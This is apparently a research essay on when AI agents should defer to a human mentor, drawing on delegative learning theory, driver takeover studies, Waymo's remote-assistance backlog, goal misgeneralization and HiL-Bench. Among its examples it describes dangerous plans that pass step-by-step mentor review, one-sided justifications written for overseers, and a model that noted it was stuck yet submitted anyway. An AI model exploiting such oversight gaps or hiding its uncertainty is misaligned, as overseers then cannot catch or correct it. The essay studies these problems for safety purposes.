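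A program that learns only from records is at risk in both cases, while one that calls the caretaker is at risk only when the caretaker doesn't know the answer. This risk can be worse, though, because the program treats the answer as correct. Plaut and colleagues' agent would add the guess about the heat pump to its record and reuse it in similar situations. In the models behind these theorems, the mentor always supplies an action and cannot answer "I don't know". Allowing that answer would be useful, but the agent would then need a fallback for when it receives it.

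The program can also learn from the settings a caretaker doesn't use. Suppose only one boiler setting is optimal in some state, and the program has called a 0.1-sane caretaker 44 times there without seeing a particular setting. If that setting were optimal, the chance of this would be below 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%, so the program has good reason to think it isn't. If the program has never called in that state, it can't tell whether the setting is dangerous or just hasn't been needed. In both cases, Kosoy's agent avoids the setting until the caretaker sometimes uses it under every surviving hypothesis.

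### Inheriting a state from the agent

An ε-sane mentor must be sane in every state, including those that only the agent would bring about. Suppose the caretaker raises the boiler pressure by a tenth of a bar on one evening in ten and lowers it on the others, whatever the current pressure. A higher pressure earns slightly more reward, and raising it always passes the program's test because the caretaker sometimes does so. The program therefore raises it every evening, by a total of two bar after 20 evenings. The chance that the caretaker would have made the same 20 choices is 10⁻²⁰.

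If the program calls at that point, it hands over a boiler in a condition no caretaker has ever dealt with. The theorem assumes the caretaker will handle it without lasting loss. This is a strong assumption because, under Kosoy's definition of a safe action, a state counts as safe if the best possible policy could still save the boiler, even if no human could work out how. Ebtekar and Cohen leave the same difficulty open for Golden Handcuffs, where each mentor takes over after other policies have acted.

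The agent might even change the mentor. MIRI mentions that Kosoy also applied delegative learning to *corruption*, where the reward signal no longer matches what the designers intended and the mentor may have become unreliable too. The method treats every corrupt state as a trap, which works if the mentor, while still reliable, never does anything that leads to such a state.

A mentor may also avoid a danger without knowing it exists. Suppose one sequence of 40 valve settings, each open or shut, traps steam and destroys the boiler. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, so the caretaker will almost certainly never produce this one by chance. But a program that searches for extra reward may find it if the first 39 settings happen to save fuel. A caretaker who reviews each setting before it takes effect will approve all 40, because each looks ordinary on its own.

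Cohen and Hutter object to methods that rely on a mentor to step in, because the mentor may not recognize the actions that lead to a failure. When a failure takes a complicated series of actions, people may trust the mentor not to wander into it. An agent that imitates the mentor is then unlikely to wander into it either, but an agent that pursues reward under the mentor's supervision does not have this protection.

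### How drivers take over from cars

Studies of driving provide many measurements of what happens when a machine hands a task to a person. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but need a driver to take over when they reach their limits. In one analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, the mean time between the request and the driver's first deliberate input ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, averaging 2.72 seconds.

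These times have a long-tailed distribution, so a car that allows only the average will give many drivers too little time. Drivers can also make a first input before they are in control. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds, but one study found that drivers still had low awareness of the situation with that much time. Liang and colleagues calculated from the time limits recommended in individual studies that drivers need an average of six more seconds after the first input, more than twice as long as the input itself takes.

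Asking much earlier does not solve the problem, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, and the review found that results get worse when the time limit is unnecessarily long. Many of these studies used simulators, and according to the review, times in real cars can differ substantially. In one set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds.

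Even drivers who are already supervising the car do not restore safety immediately when they take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars controlled speed and steering, while the driver remained responsible. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the safety margin as the time until a collision if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the margin fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average margin reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

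This does not mean the drivers made things worse. The gap was already closing, braking takes time to work, and nobody knows what the system would have done if it had stayed on. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. But these figures are good evidence that danger can keep growing for a while after a competent mentor takes control. A deferral rule that waits until the last safe moment for the *agent* to act may therefore leave the mentor too little time. Calling the mentor earlier requires the agent to predict the danger earlier, so the rule again depends partly on the agent's world-model.

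### Asking experts what they would have done

In DAgger, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the expert does not have to rush, because it gives advice only after the episode is over. The expert must judge situations it did not create, without controlling what happens next.

*HG-DAgger* (2018) assumes that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control. The expert watches the learner, takes over when this seems necessary, and keeps control until ready to hand it back. The learner trains on what the expert did while in control. The assumption seems plausible, since braking comes more naturally to most drivers than saying how hard they would have braked. But the expert is responsible for safety during training, so they must watch the learner constantly and recognize when its behaviour is dangerous.

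Other systems let the robot decide when to ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel when a group of learned policies disagree about what to do, and as risky when the robot estimates a low chance of completing the task. This saves the expert's time but relies on the robot's own estimates to detect danger. If all the policies agree on opening the bypass at −18 °C and the robot estimates a high chance of success, it does not ask for help.

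### Eight hundred cars in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

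Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal. Cars that had asked for confirmation waited until somebody answered, some at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

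During those 11 hours, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car.

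The theorems about deferring agents concern how often one agent calls over its lifetime and do not limit how many agents call at once. Suppose a caretaker looks after 200 buildings, each building's program calls once a month on average, and a call takes 15 minutes. Spread out, the calls take less than two hours a day. But on the first hard frost, all 200 programs face the same unfamiliar situation. If they all call within the hour, the caretaker has 50 hours of work, and most of the boilers may be lost before he or she reaches them. Agents that call when something is new are especially likely to call together, because a new situation often affects all of them at once.

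A prompt answer can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The investigation is not finished, but on these facts the car was right to stop, and deferring to the worker made the outcome worse.

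### Several mentors

Adding mentors to compensate for a fallible or busy one can raise performance but reduce safety. In Golden Handcuffs, a skilled new mentor can help the agent considerably, but any of the mentors may be the first to cause a disaster. If each of five mentors independently has a 1% chance of opening the wrong valve at some point, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%.

Mentors can also vote. If three caretakers each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes because they learned from the same faulty manual, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Voting also triples the number of answers needed, so it makes a backlog like San Francisco's worse unless the number of mentors grows too.

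### Helping the mentor to decide

Some remedies give the mentor more time or better information. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, rather than give every driver the same number of seconds. The car then needs a good model of the driver, including how tired or distracted they are, and must detect the problem early enough to offer that much time.

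Kosoy has suggested that the mentor keep a diary of the reasons for complicated actions. Before carrying out a complicated plan, the agent would also have to write down its reasons, in terms the mentor could have used. For the sequence of 40 valve settings, the caretaker would then see a written plan instead of one harmless setting at a time. This could help a great deal with dangers that the caretaker would recognize once somebody pointed them out. But the agent could write down every argument for the plan and none against it. Kosoy accepts that the diary is not enough by itself and hopes to strengthen it with a form of debate.

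### Stopping until somebody answers

An agent that cannot reach its mentor could stop and wait, but whether that is safe depends on where it stops and for how long. The program with the unlabelled valves cannot wait, because the pressure is rising. A car can usually wait at a junction for a minute, but in San Francisco so many cars waited for so long that they blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park out of the way. This is a much better way to stop, but the car has to find a suitable place and drive there.

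Stopping also does not remove the need for people. According to SFCTA, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its disabled cars. These responders had more urgent work during the power cut.

Waymo's main technical remedies aim to prevent the backlog instead. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark an area as having lost power, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This probably would have helped on December 20, since the cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully. However, if a car sends fewer requests and misreads a junction, a person is less likely to check before it drives on.

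## One task under each rule, and the measured cost of asking

Every call to a mentor causes some loss, and failing to call may cause a far greater one. This section uses an invented task to compare these losses under each rule in the same units, then turns to experiments that show how well trained agents choose when to ask.

### A process that fails on its tenth use

Suppose a program runs a small chemical plant for 100 days. Each morning it chooses between an old process, which earns 0.5 that day, and a new one, which earns 0.9. It assigns 98% probability to hypothesis A, under which the new process is harmless, and 2% to hypothesis B, under which the first use ruins the plant for good. Neither hypothesis is correct. Each use wears down a seal, and the tenth ruins the plant, which earns nothing from that day on. An engineer acts as the program's mentor.

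Running the old process every day earns 50 over the 100 days. Running the new one every day earns 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 before the seal fails. The best plan is to use the new process nine times and the old one for the other 91 days, which earns 8.1 + 45.5 = 53.6.

The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter considers hypotheses from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. With β = 0.95, A is enough, so the program runs the new process every day and earns 8.1. With β = 0.99, the program must also consider B. The new process then has a worst-case value of zero, so the program keeps the old one.

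This caution lasts only until somebody tries the new process. If the program believes the engineer would run the new process every day, its rule for deferring makes it hand over control on about 20% of days. Suppose the first handover comes on day five and the engineer tries the new process once. The plant survives, which refutes B. The program is now certain of A, so it runs the new process itself and ruins the plant after eight successful days, having earned 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. It doesn't call the engineer again, because under A no mentor could do better than the program's own plan.

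Adding a third hypothesis, C, under which the tenth use is fatal, can prevent this. Suppose A starts with a probability of 96% and B and C start with 2% each. After the engineer's trial, A has 98% and C has 2%, so at β = 0.99 the program considers both and plans to stop after nine uses. But if C had started with 0.5%, A would have 99.5% after the trial and the program would ignore C. More successful days would not help, because A and C make the same predictions until the tenth use. Even when the program considers C, it may hand over to an engineer who doesn't know about the seal and makes the tenth use.

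### The same plant under the other rules

A partial hypothesis could specify only that the old process earns 0.5 and leave the new one open. That hypothesis is true, and a program with no other hypothesis earns 50. If the program also gives A a probability of 98% and averages the worst-case values, it calculates the new process's value as 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88 and runs that process until the plant fails.

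Now suppose the engineer knows about the seal and always stops after nine uses. An imitator whose only mentor-models are "always old" and "always new" rules out the first after one demonstration. It then follows the second past the ninth use and earns 8.1. If it also has the model "new nine times, then old", the leading models predict different actions on day ten, and one call to the engineer then saves the plant.

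Under the similarity rule of Plaut and colleagues, the outcome depends on how a situation is described. If the description includes the raw materials and the weather but not the number of uses, day ten may look identical to day one. The program then reuses the engineer's advice from day one, which was correct at the time. If the description includes the number of uses, and a difference of one use counts as unfamiliar, the program can call the engineer on each of the first ten days. On the tenth, the engineer tells it to run the old process. The count then stays at nine, so this advice covers the remaining 90 days and the program earns 53.6.

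Calibration fails for a similar reason. Suppose the engineer runs the new process for the first week, and the designers use the records from those seven days to set a conformal threshold. With seven records, the lowest error rate they can permit is one in eight. The new process was the right choice on all seven days, and the program strongly favours it, so the program acts alone from day eight. It ruins the plant on day ten. The proof requires every order of the days to be equally likely, but wear makes the order matter.

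If the owners can repair the plant for 20 and then return to the old process for 90 days, the total is 8.1 − 20 + 45 = 33.1. The mistake is now recoverable, but never trying the new process would still have earned 16.9 more. The repair would have to cost less than 3.1 for trying the new process to earn more than avoiding it. The program must also learn not to use the new process again, which is difficult because its surviving hypothesis gave the failure a probability of zero. If it went back to the new process after each repair, it would lose 11.9 every ten days.

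A nine-day horizon makes A accurate enough, since A is correct about the first nine uses. The program earns 8.1 in its first nine-day task, compared with 4.5 from the old process. The program can earn 0.9 every day if somebody fits a new seal between tasks; otherwise, the second task starts with the tenth use. Choosing nine days instead of ten also takes luck or knowledge of the seal.

Calling the well-informed engineer every morning earns 53.6 before subtracting the cost of the calls, which is only 3.6 more than the old process earns. The 100 calls are therefore worthwhile only if each costs less than 0.036. The similarity rule could work with ten calls, which would be worthwhile at up to 0.36 each. The table compares each result with the best plan's 53.6.

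| Rule | Assumption broken | Reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, β = 0.95 | the truth is in the class | 8.1 | 45.5 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.99, nobody tries the new process | the truth is in the class | 50 | 3.6 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.99, engineer's trial on day five | the truth is in the class | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Partial hypothesis alone | none | 50 | 3.6 |
| Imitator that cannot count uses | the mentor's policy is in the class | 8.1 | 45.5 |
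| Similarity without the number of uses | the description of the situation is complete | 8.1 | 45.5 |
| Calibration on the first week | the order of the days does not matter | 8.1 | 45.5 |
| Repair for 20, then the old process | none | 33.1 | 20.5 |
| Nine-day tasks, same seal | each task starts afresh | 8.1 | 45.5 |
| Informed engineer, called every day | none | 53.6 | 0, minus the cost of calls |

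Caution appears to sacrifice little here because the new process is dangerous. If A were true, the new process would earn 90, and a program that kept to the old one would earn 40 less. If an engineer needlessly stopped the new process after nine uses, the loss would be 36.4.

### Asking after the coin has gone by

The plant program could fail because it had no representation of wear. Trained networks can have a similar gap. In *CoinRun*, a simple video game, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right and tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run to the right and often jumped over the coin. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent pursues a goal that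 matched the intended one only during training.

A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as mentor. Each test covered 1,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The first agent asked the mentor for a single action whenever a score crossed a threshold. Five of the scores measured the agent's uncertainty about its own actions, such as a low probability for its most probable action. The designers chose how often the agent asked for help by setting each threshold from scores recorded in training. A threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask on about 20% of steps.

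Asking always beat acting alone, even when the agent asked very rarely. But with these five scores, the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. It was rarely uncertain when it met the coin, because it was confidently pursuing the wrong goal.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, which learns a tight sphere around familiar inputs and treats distance from its centre as a sign of novelty. It did best when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five uncertainty scores and roughly matched the novelty detector, likely because random requests also come early in a level, when the mentor can still lead the agent to the coin.

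To find out how much better the timing could be, they trained two more policies on the test levels, solely to decide who should act. Both did far better than asking at random, and also better than the mentor alone. The policy given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. This is good evidence that the internal features contained little or no information about the coin, and so that no threshold on them could have made the agent ask when the coin appeared.

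Asking at random would work much worse in the plant than in CoinRun, because the program in the plant has to call on one particular morning. In CoinRun, the mentor can help at many points before the agent passes the coin, and missing the coin loses only one game.

### Nineteen tasks and a price for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent, called the novice, had mastered easier or different versions of each task and had never worked with the expert before the test. The researchers compared 23 methods and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies.

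They also put a price on help. If R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, each step under the expert's control earns

task reward − α · R̄,

where α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert typically earns 10 in 50 steps, so that R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, each step of help costs 0.1, and handing over the whole task leaves a reward of 5. With α = 1 it leaves about nothing. Each method's score combines its results over several values of α.

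No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. A designer has to choose the threshold or the rate of asking without access to the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the test by giving the training tasks to a deliberately undertrained novice, with the ordinary novice as its expert. Settings chosen this way worked well, and those chosen with full knowledge of the test did little better in most environments.

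A network trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the methods in ten environments. This suggests a problem with the type of rule, because one cut-off on one score cannot express a good plan for sharing control. Networks given the raw observations beat those given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 environments, so the gap found in CoinRun seems to be common. Both studies used simulated experts, which never tire or misunderstand a request.

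### When advice makes things worse

An agent can also lose reward by asking too often. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026), a learner in a small grid world could ask a language model which action to take. The model had either 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters and was often wrong. Before each call, the learner predicted the possible answers and estimated how much reward it would gain by responding to them. It called the model only if this gain, minus a margin for error, was at least the penalty for the call.

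On the task of walking to an object, the learner's return was about 0.03 higher than with never asking. It made 75 calls to the smaller model or 82 to the larger one over 60 episodes, while a learner that always asked made about 3,400. Always asking was worse than never asking, because poor advice overrode a policy that was improving. A rule based only on the learner's uncertainty also did worse than never asking, because that uncertainty was above the threshold almost everywhere.

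But the improvement came mostly from making few calls rather than from timing them well. When Shihab and colleagues held the number of calls fixed, the learner beat random timing for only one of the four combinations of task and model, and it never beat asking early in each episode. On a second task the advice brought no measurable benefit, yet the learner still made 59 to 65 calls. The version with a proved guarantee required a margin of about 2.14, larger than any benefit the advice could have, so it never asked for advice.

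### Gaps in the instructions

Language-model agents can ask questions in words but often fail to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a database question might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated human, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it. The researchers tested four leading models of early 2026, and the results for three of them are below. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

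| Model | Task | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
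| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The GPT models usually failed by forming a wrong belief and acting on it without noticing a gap. Claude often noticed. In 45% of its failures of one broad type, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. So an accurate sense of uncertainty is not enough unless the agent acts on it.

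Many gaps become visible only during the work. When Claude had the instructions but could not inspect the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, down from 61%. The plant is harder still, because nine days of successful work there give no hint of the danger.

Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks of one kind. They rewarded each useful question with 0.3, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a further reward based on the share of gaps the model found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model learned something more general than a list of facts that database questions tend to omit.

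### Learning from help that worked

A robot can also use the results of earlier help to learn when to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that explores tunnels while a person supervises remotely. A simple rule would alert the person whenever the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or has explored nothing new for ten seconds. But the person may not be able to help, and novices often give poor directions.

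The researchers instead trained the robot on recordings of 134 simulated runs. It learned to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened, and it received extra reward for requests that led to progress. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, this policy explored more efficiently and sent fewer needless alerts than the simple rule. It also supported novices better without making experts less effective.

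The outcomes in the records can correct a robot that is confident and wrong, so this approach doesn't rely only on the robot's uncertainty. It suits tunnels well, since a robot that gets stuck usually survives and leaves a useful record. At the plant, the robot can't learn from the records that a tenth use is dangerous, because the first one recorded is the one that ruins the plant.

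## Whether the substitutes only move the requirement

Each guarantee that drops a true world-model assumes something else instead. A sceptic can argue that this only moves the problem:

1. Without some assumption about the true world, no guarantee survives a trap.
2. Each substitute for realizability is an assumption of that kind.
3. Past data cannot confirm it.
4. The agent therefore depends on an unverified fact, just as it did under realizability.

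The first three claims are mostly right, but "just as" is the weak point in the last one, because the substitutes differ greatly in how demanding they are, who can check them, and what happens when they are slightly wrong.

### Guarantees about conduct and about outcomes

The example of the two unlabelled valves supports the first claim, since no program is guaranteed to save the boiler in both buildings without something extra, such as a caretaker who knows the valves.

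Some guarantees need no assumption of this kind because they concern only the agent's conduct. A program built with suitable paired copies of its world-models is never the first to open either valve, whatever the building is like. But the tenants care about the boiler, and if the caretaker picks the wrong valve 5% of the time, perfect deference protects the boiler only 95% of the time. A guarantee about the outcome therefore also needs an assumption about the caretaker.

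Doing without a mentor doesn't reduce the number of assumptions. Plaut and colleagues describe two methods that satisfy initially unknown safety constraints without outside help. Both assume that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, that someone resets it periodically, and that it observes the safety cost of its actions.

### Which substitutes are realizability again

Four of the substitutes still require the truth to be on a list, and change only what the list contains:

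- world-models, in a class large enough to include the true one
- partial hypotheses, at least one of them both true and specific enough to be useful
- mentor-models, including one that predicts the caretaker correctly
- policies, in a known class that includes the caretaker's.

The sceptic is right about the form of these assumptions, but they may still be easier to satisfy because a mentor-model, for example, can leave out much of the building. Designers can also make each assumption more likely to hold by adding entries to the list, though this usually requires more questions or more computation.

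Other substitutes involve no list, so adding hypotheses to the program does not make them more likely to be true. Exchangeability concerns how cases arrive, and resets concern what happens between episodes. A short horizon limits how far ahead the task or the agent's goal extends. Having a competent mentor on call depends on a person's knowledge and working hours. Local generalization concerns which old advice is safe to reuse, although the theorems that use it also require the mentor's policy to be in a known class.

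The sceptic could correctly answer that assuming exchangeability also means assuming that the truth belongs to a set, the set of all processes in which order does not matter. But the program never has to represent this set, assign probabilities to its members or plan with them. If "realizability" covers this case too, it means only that some assumption is true, and the second claim becomes true by definition.

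### What data can confirm

For any of these assumptions, we can imagine two worlds with the same past, where the assumption fails tonight in only one of them. In that world, the caretaker who has been right for thirty years might be wrong about a heat pump, or the engineer who resets the simulator might go home early. Plaut and colleagues mention one attempt to learn from records which changes are irreversible. If one state always comes before another, the agent infers that the change can't be undone. That is sensible for changes already in the records, but the records don't include opening the valves, because nobody has ever done it.

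However, a program may have data from the new situation before it has to act. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that then receives scans showing COVID-19. The paper's method, Rejectron, uses labelled old cases and a batch of unlabelled new ones.

1. Pick a rule h from the class that fits the old cases.
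2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on the old cases but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new ones.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and search again among the cases that remain.
4. Stop when no such rule is left, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

The new cases can be anything, even cases chosen by an adversary who knows h. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the new cases it accepts, the true rule would meet the criteria in step 2, so the search would have continued. This argument works only if the true rule is in the class and the right answers have not changed between the old cases and the new ones.

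Suppose the program has 10,000 nights of the caretaker's choices about the bypass, 10,000 temperature readings from a colder building, and a class of single-threshold rules that includes the right one. With 99% probability, it acts wrongly on at most 19% of nights in the colder building and abstains on at most 9.5% of nights like the old ones. Both figures shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of nights, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general. But if the bypass must stay shut on extremely cold nights, no single threshold can express the right rule, and the program still freezes the bypass without abstaining. Adding rules with a second threshold helps only if such nights make up more than ε of the new readings.

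A coarser method accepts or rejects the whole batch. It must accept if old and new cases come from the same source, and whenever it accepts, its error on the new cases must be small. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient method of this kind can be turned into one that abstains case by case. When the coarser method rejects, it has distinguished a sample of new cases from a sample of old ones. Swapping the cases one at a time shows that it can also distinguish a single new case from an old one slightly better than chance. The conversion combines many of these weak judgments and abstains in regions that contain almost only new cases.

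Data can partly replace the assumption that new cases resemble old ones, but only for a program that already assumes the true rule is in its class. The sceptic is right about this substitute, because it only moves the requirement back to realizability.

The exchange can also require a lot of computation. Klivans and colleagues show that without limits on how the training inputs are distributed, both kinds of method are hard to compute even for *halfspaces*, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) avoids this by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. Klivans and colleagues instead let the learner, before seeing the new batch, request the right answer for inputs it chooses. A deferring agent could do this by asking its mentor hypothetical questions.

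When cases arrive one at a time, the learner has no batch to inspect. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rates for the setting of Goel and colleagues (2023), in which an adversary inserts some of the cases. The rates depend on the VC dimension d of the class of candidate rules. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, mistakes over T rounds are of order d log T. If it does not, and the adversary fixes its plan in advance, mistakes and needless abstentions can both be of order √(dT). The guarantees extend to learners that never see the answer after abstaining, but the setting still requires the true rule to be in the class.

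### A weaker assumption can achieve less

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that a substitute can be a weaker requirement than a true world-model. One example is requiring the class to contain the true *value function*, which gives the long-run reward available after each action in each state. This is weaker because a true world-model determines the true value function, but many different worlds share the same value function.

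The difference matters for a program that learns from fixed records. Suwandi cites work by Uehara and Sun (2022) on pessimistic planning with a true world-model in the class. Its guarantees hold relative to any policy that the records cover, even if the records do not cover every alternative. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a true value function is not enough even with much better coverage. In their construction, the class has only two members, one of them correct, and no policy makes any combination of state and action more than 16 times as likely as it is in the records. With S possible states, every algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as the cube root of S. Ignoring constants, this is a million records for 10¹⁸ states.

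The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*. The records include states that no policy can reach, and these states create misleading correlations. Even when the records come only from policies that somebody ran, the number of records needed still grows either with the number of states or exponentially in the coverage ratio or the horizon.

Researchers often add *Bellman completeness*, which requires that if the learner takes any candidate value function and computes what it implies one step earlier, the result is also in a class the learner has. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this is still not enough when the records cover only the best policy. In a boiler room version of their example, one of two settings leads to situation A and the other to situation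 B, each through one of a vast number of intermediate states. The records show the best action in B, but the best action in A is one of two that nobody has tried, so the program needs to find the setting that leads to B.

Each record covers a single step. Some records show which intermediate state followed a setting, and others show where an intermediate state led. The program can link two records only if the same intermediate state appears in one of each kind, which takes about √S records for S states, or a million for a trillion states. A slight difference Δ in immediate reward also identifies the right setting, but detecting it takes about 1/Δ² records. Before it has enough records for either method, the program may estimate the value function almost perfectly and still be unable to identify the safe policy.

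The known workarounds add assumptions back. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) uses records of whole runs and requires the value function of every policy to be linear in known features. Liu and colleagues combine a condition that makes the decision easier with one that makes the value function easier to estimate. An example of the first type is a clear gap between the best action and the next best. Three conditions of each type give nine learnable combinations, seven of them new.

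Enlarging the function class, the usual remedy for misspecification, makes realizability more plausible but may violate Bellman completeness, which the guarantee also requires. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class can make the violation more severe, and according to Foster and colleagues, adding a single function can be enough to break completeness.

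### Checks by other people

The claim about past data applies only to the program's own records, and people have other ways to find out. A plumber can trace the pipes behind the two valves in ten minutes and answer a question that couldn't be settled with a century of records from mild nights.

This reply is less useful than it looks, because a plumber who has traced the pipes can simply label the valves, and the program then needs no guarantee for that decision. Outside checks are more useful for general facts that affect many unforeseen decisions, such as whether the simulator restores its starting state or whether the caretaker answers the telephone at night. They also require someone to know what to look for. In the chemical plant whose seal failed on the tenth use, an inspector could have measured the wear on any day, but nobody had a reason to.

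### Making the assumption true

People can sometimes make an assumption hold. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 maintenance requests waiting. The landlord draws 99 at random, has the caretaker answer them, and uses the answers to set a conformal threshold. The random draw makes all orderings of those 99 and one more randomly chosen request equally likely. With a permitted error of 10%, the program will on average mishandle at most 10% of the other 901, wherever the requests came from and however bad its model is.

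This assumption is very far from realizability, but it covers only requests that already exist. Next winter's requests were not in the draw, and the program's own decisions this year may change them. The 10% limit is also only an average.

### Assumptions that are nearly true

Some guarantees weaken only slightly when their assumption is slightly false. If one new evening in 100 comes from a different source than the calibration evenings, a conformal limit of 10% rises to at most 11%.

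Abstention is more sensitive to misspecification. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both old and new cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee a total of errors and needless abstentions much below √η, and that their method comes close to this limit. If η is 0.01%, √η is 1%, which is a hundred times larger.

The same square root appears for Goel and colleagues' imitator, which stops when a validator disagrees. Let Δ be the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the mentor's at some point in a run. With K validators, validator mistakes cause needless stops in roughly a share KΔ of runs. The imitator stops too late in roughly a share 1/K, so late stops are more common with fewer validators. These shares are equal when K is 1/√Δ. For Δ = 0.0001, this means 100 validators, and the limits on needless stops and on the share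 of the maximum possible loss are both about 2%, before any allowance for limited data.

That guarantee counts only losses from before the imitator stops. If the program damages the boiler and then hands it over to the mentor, the guarantee doesn't count the cold nights that follow. Another guarantee from Goel and colleagues does count them, because it compares the entire run, including the part the mentor finishes, with a run by the mentor alone. But it assumes that the mentor's policy is in the class, so it has no proof for a misspecified class.

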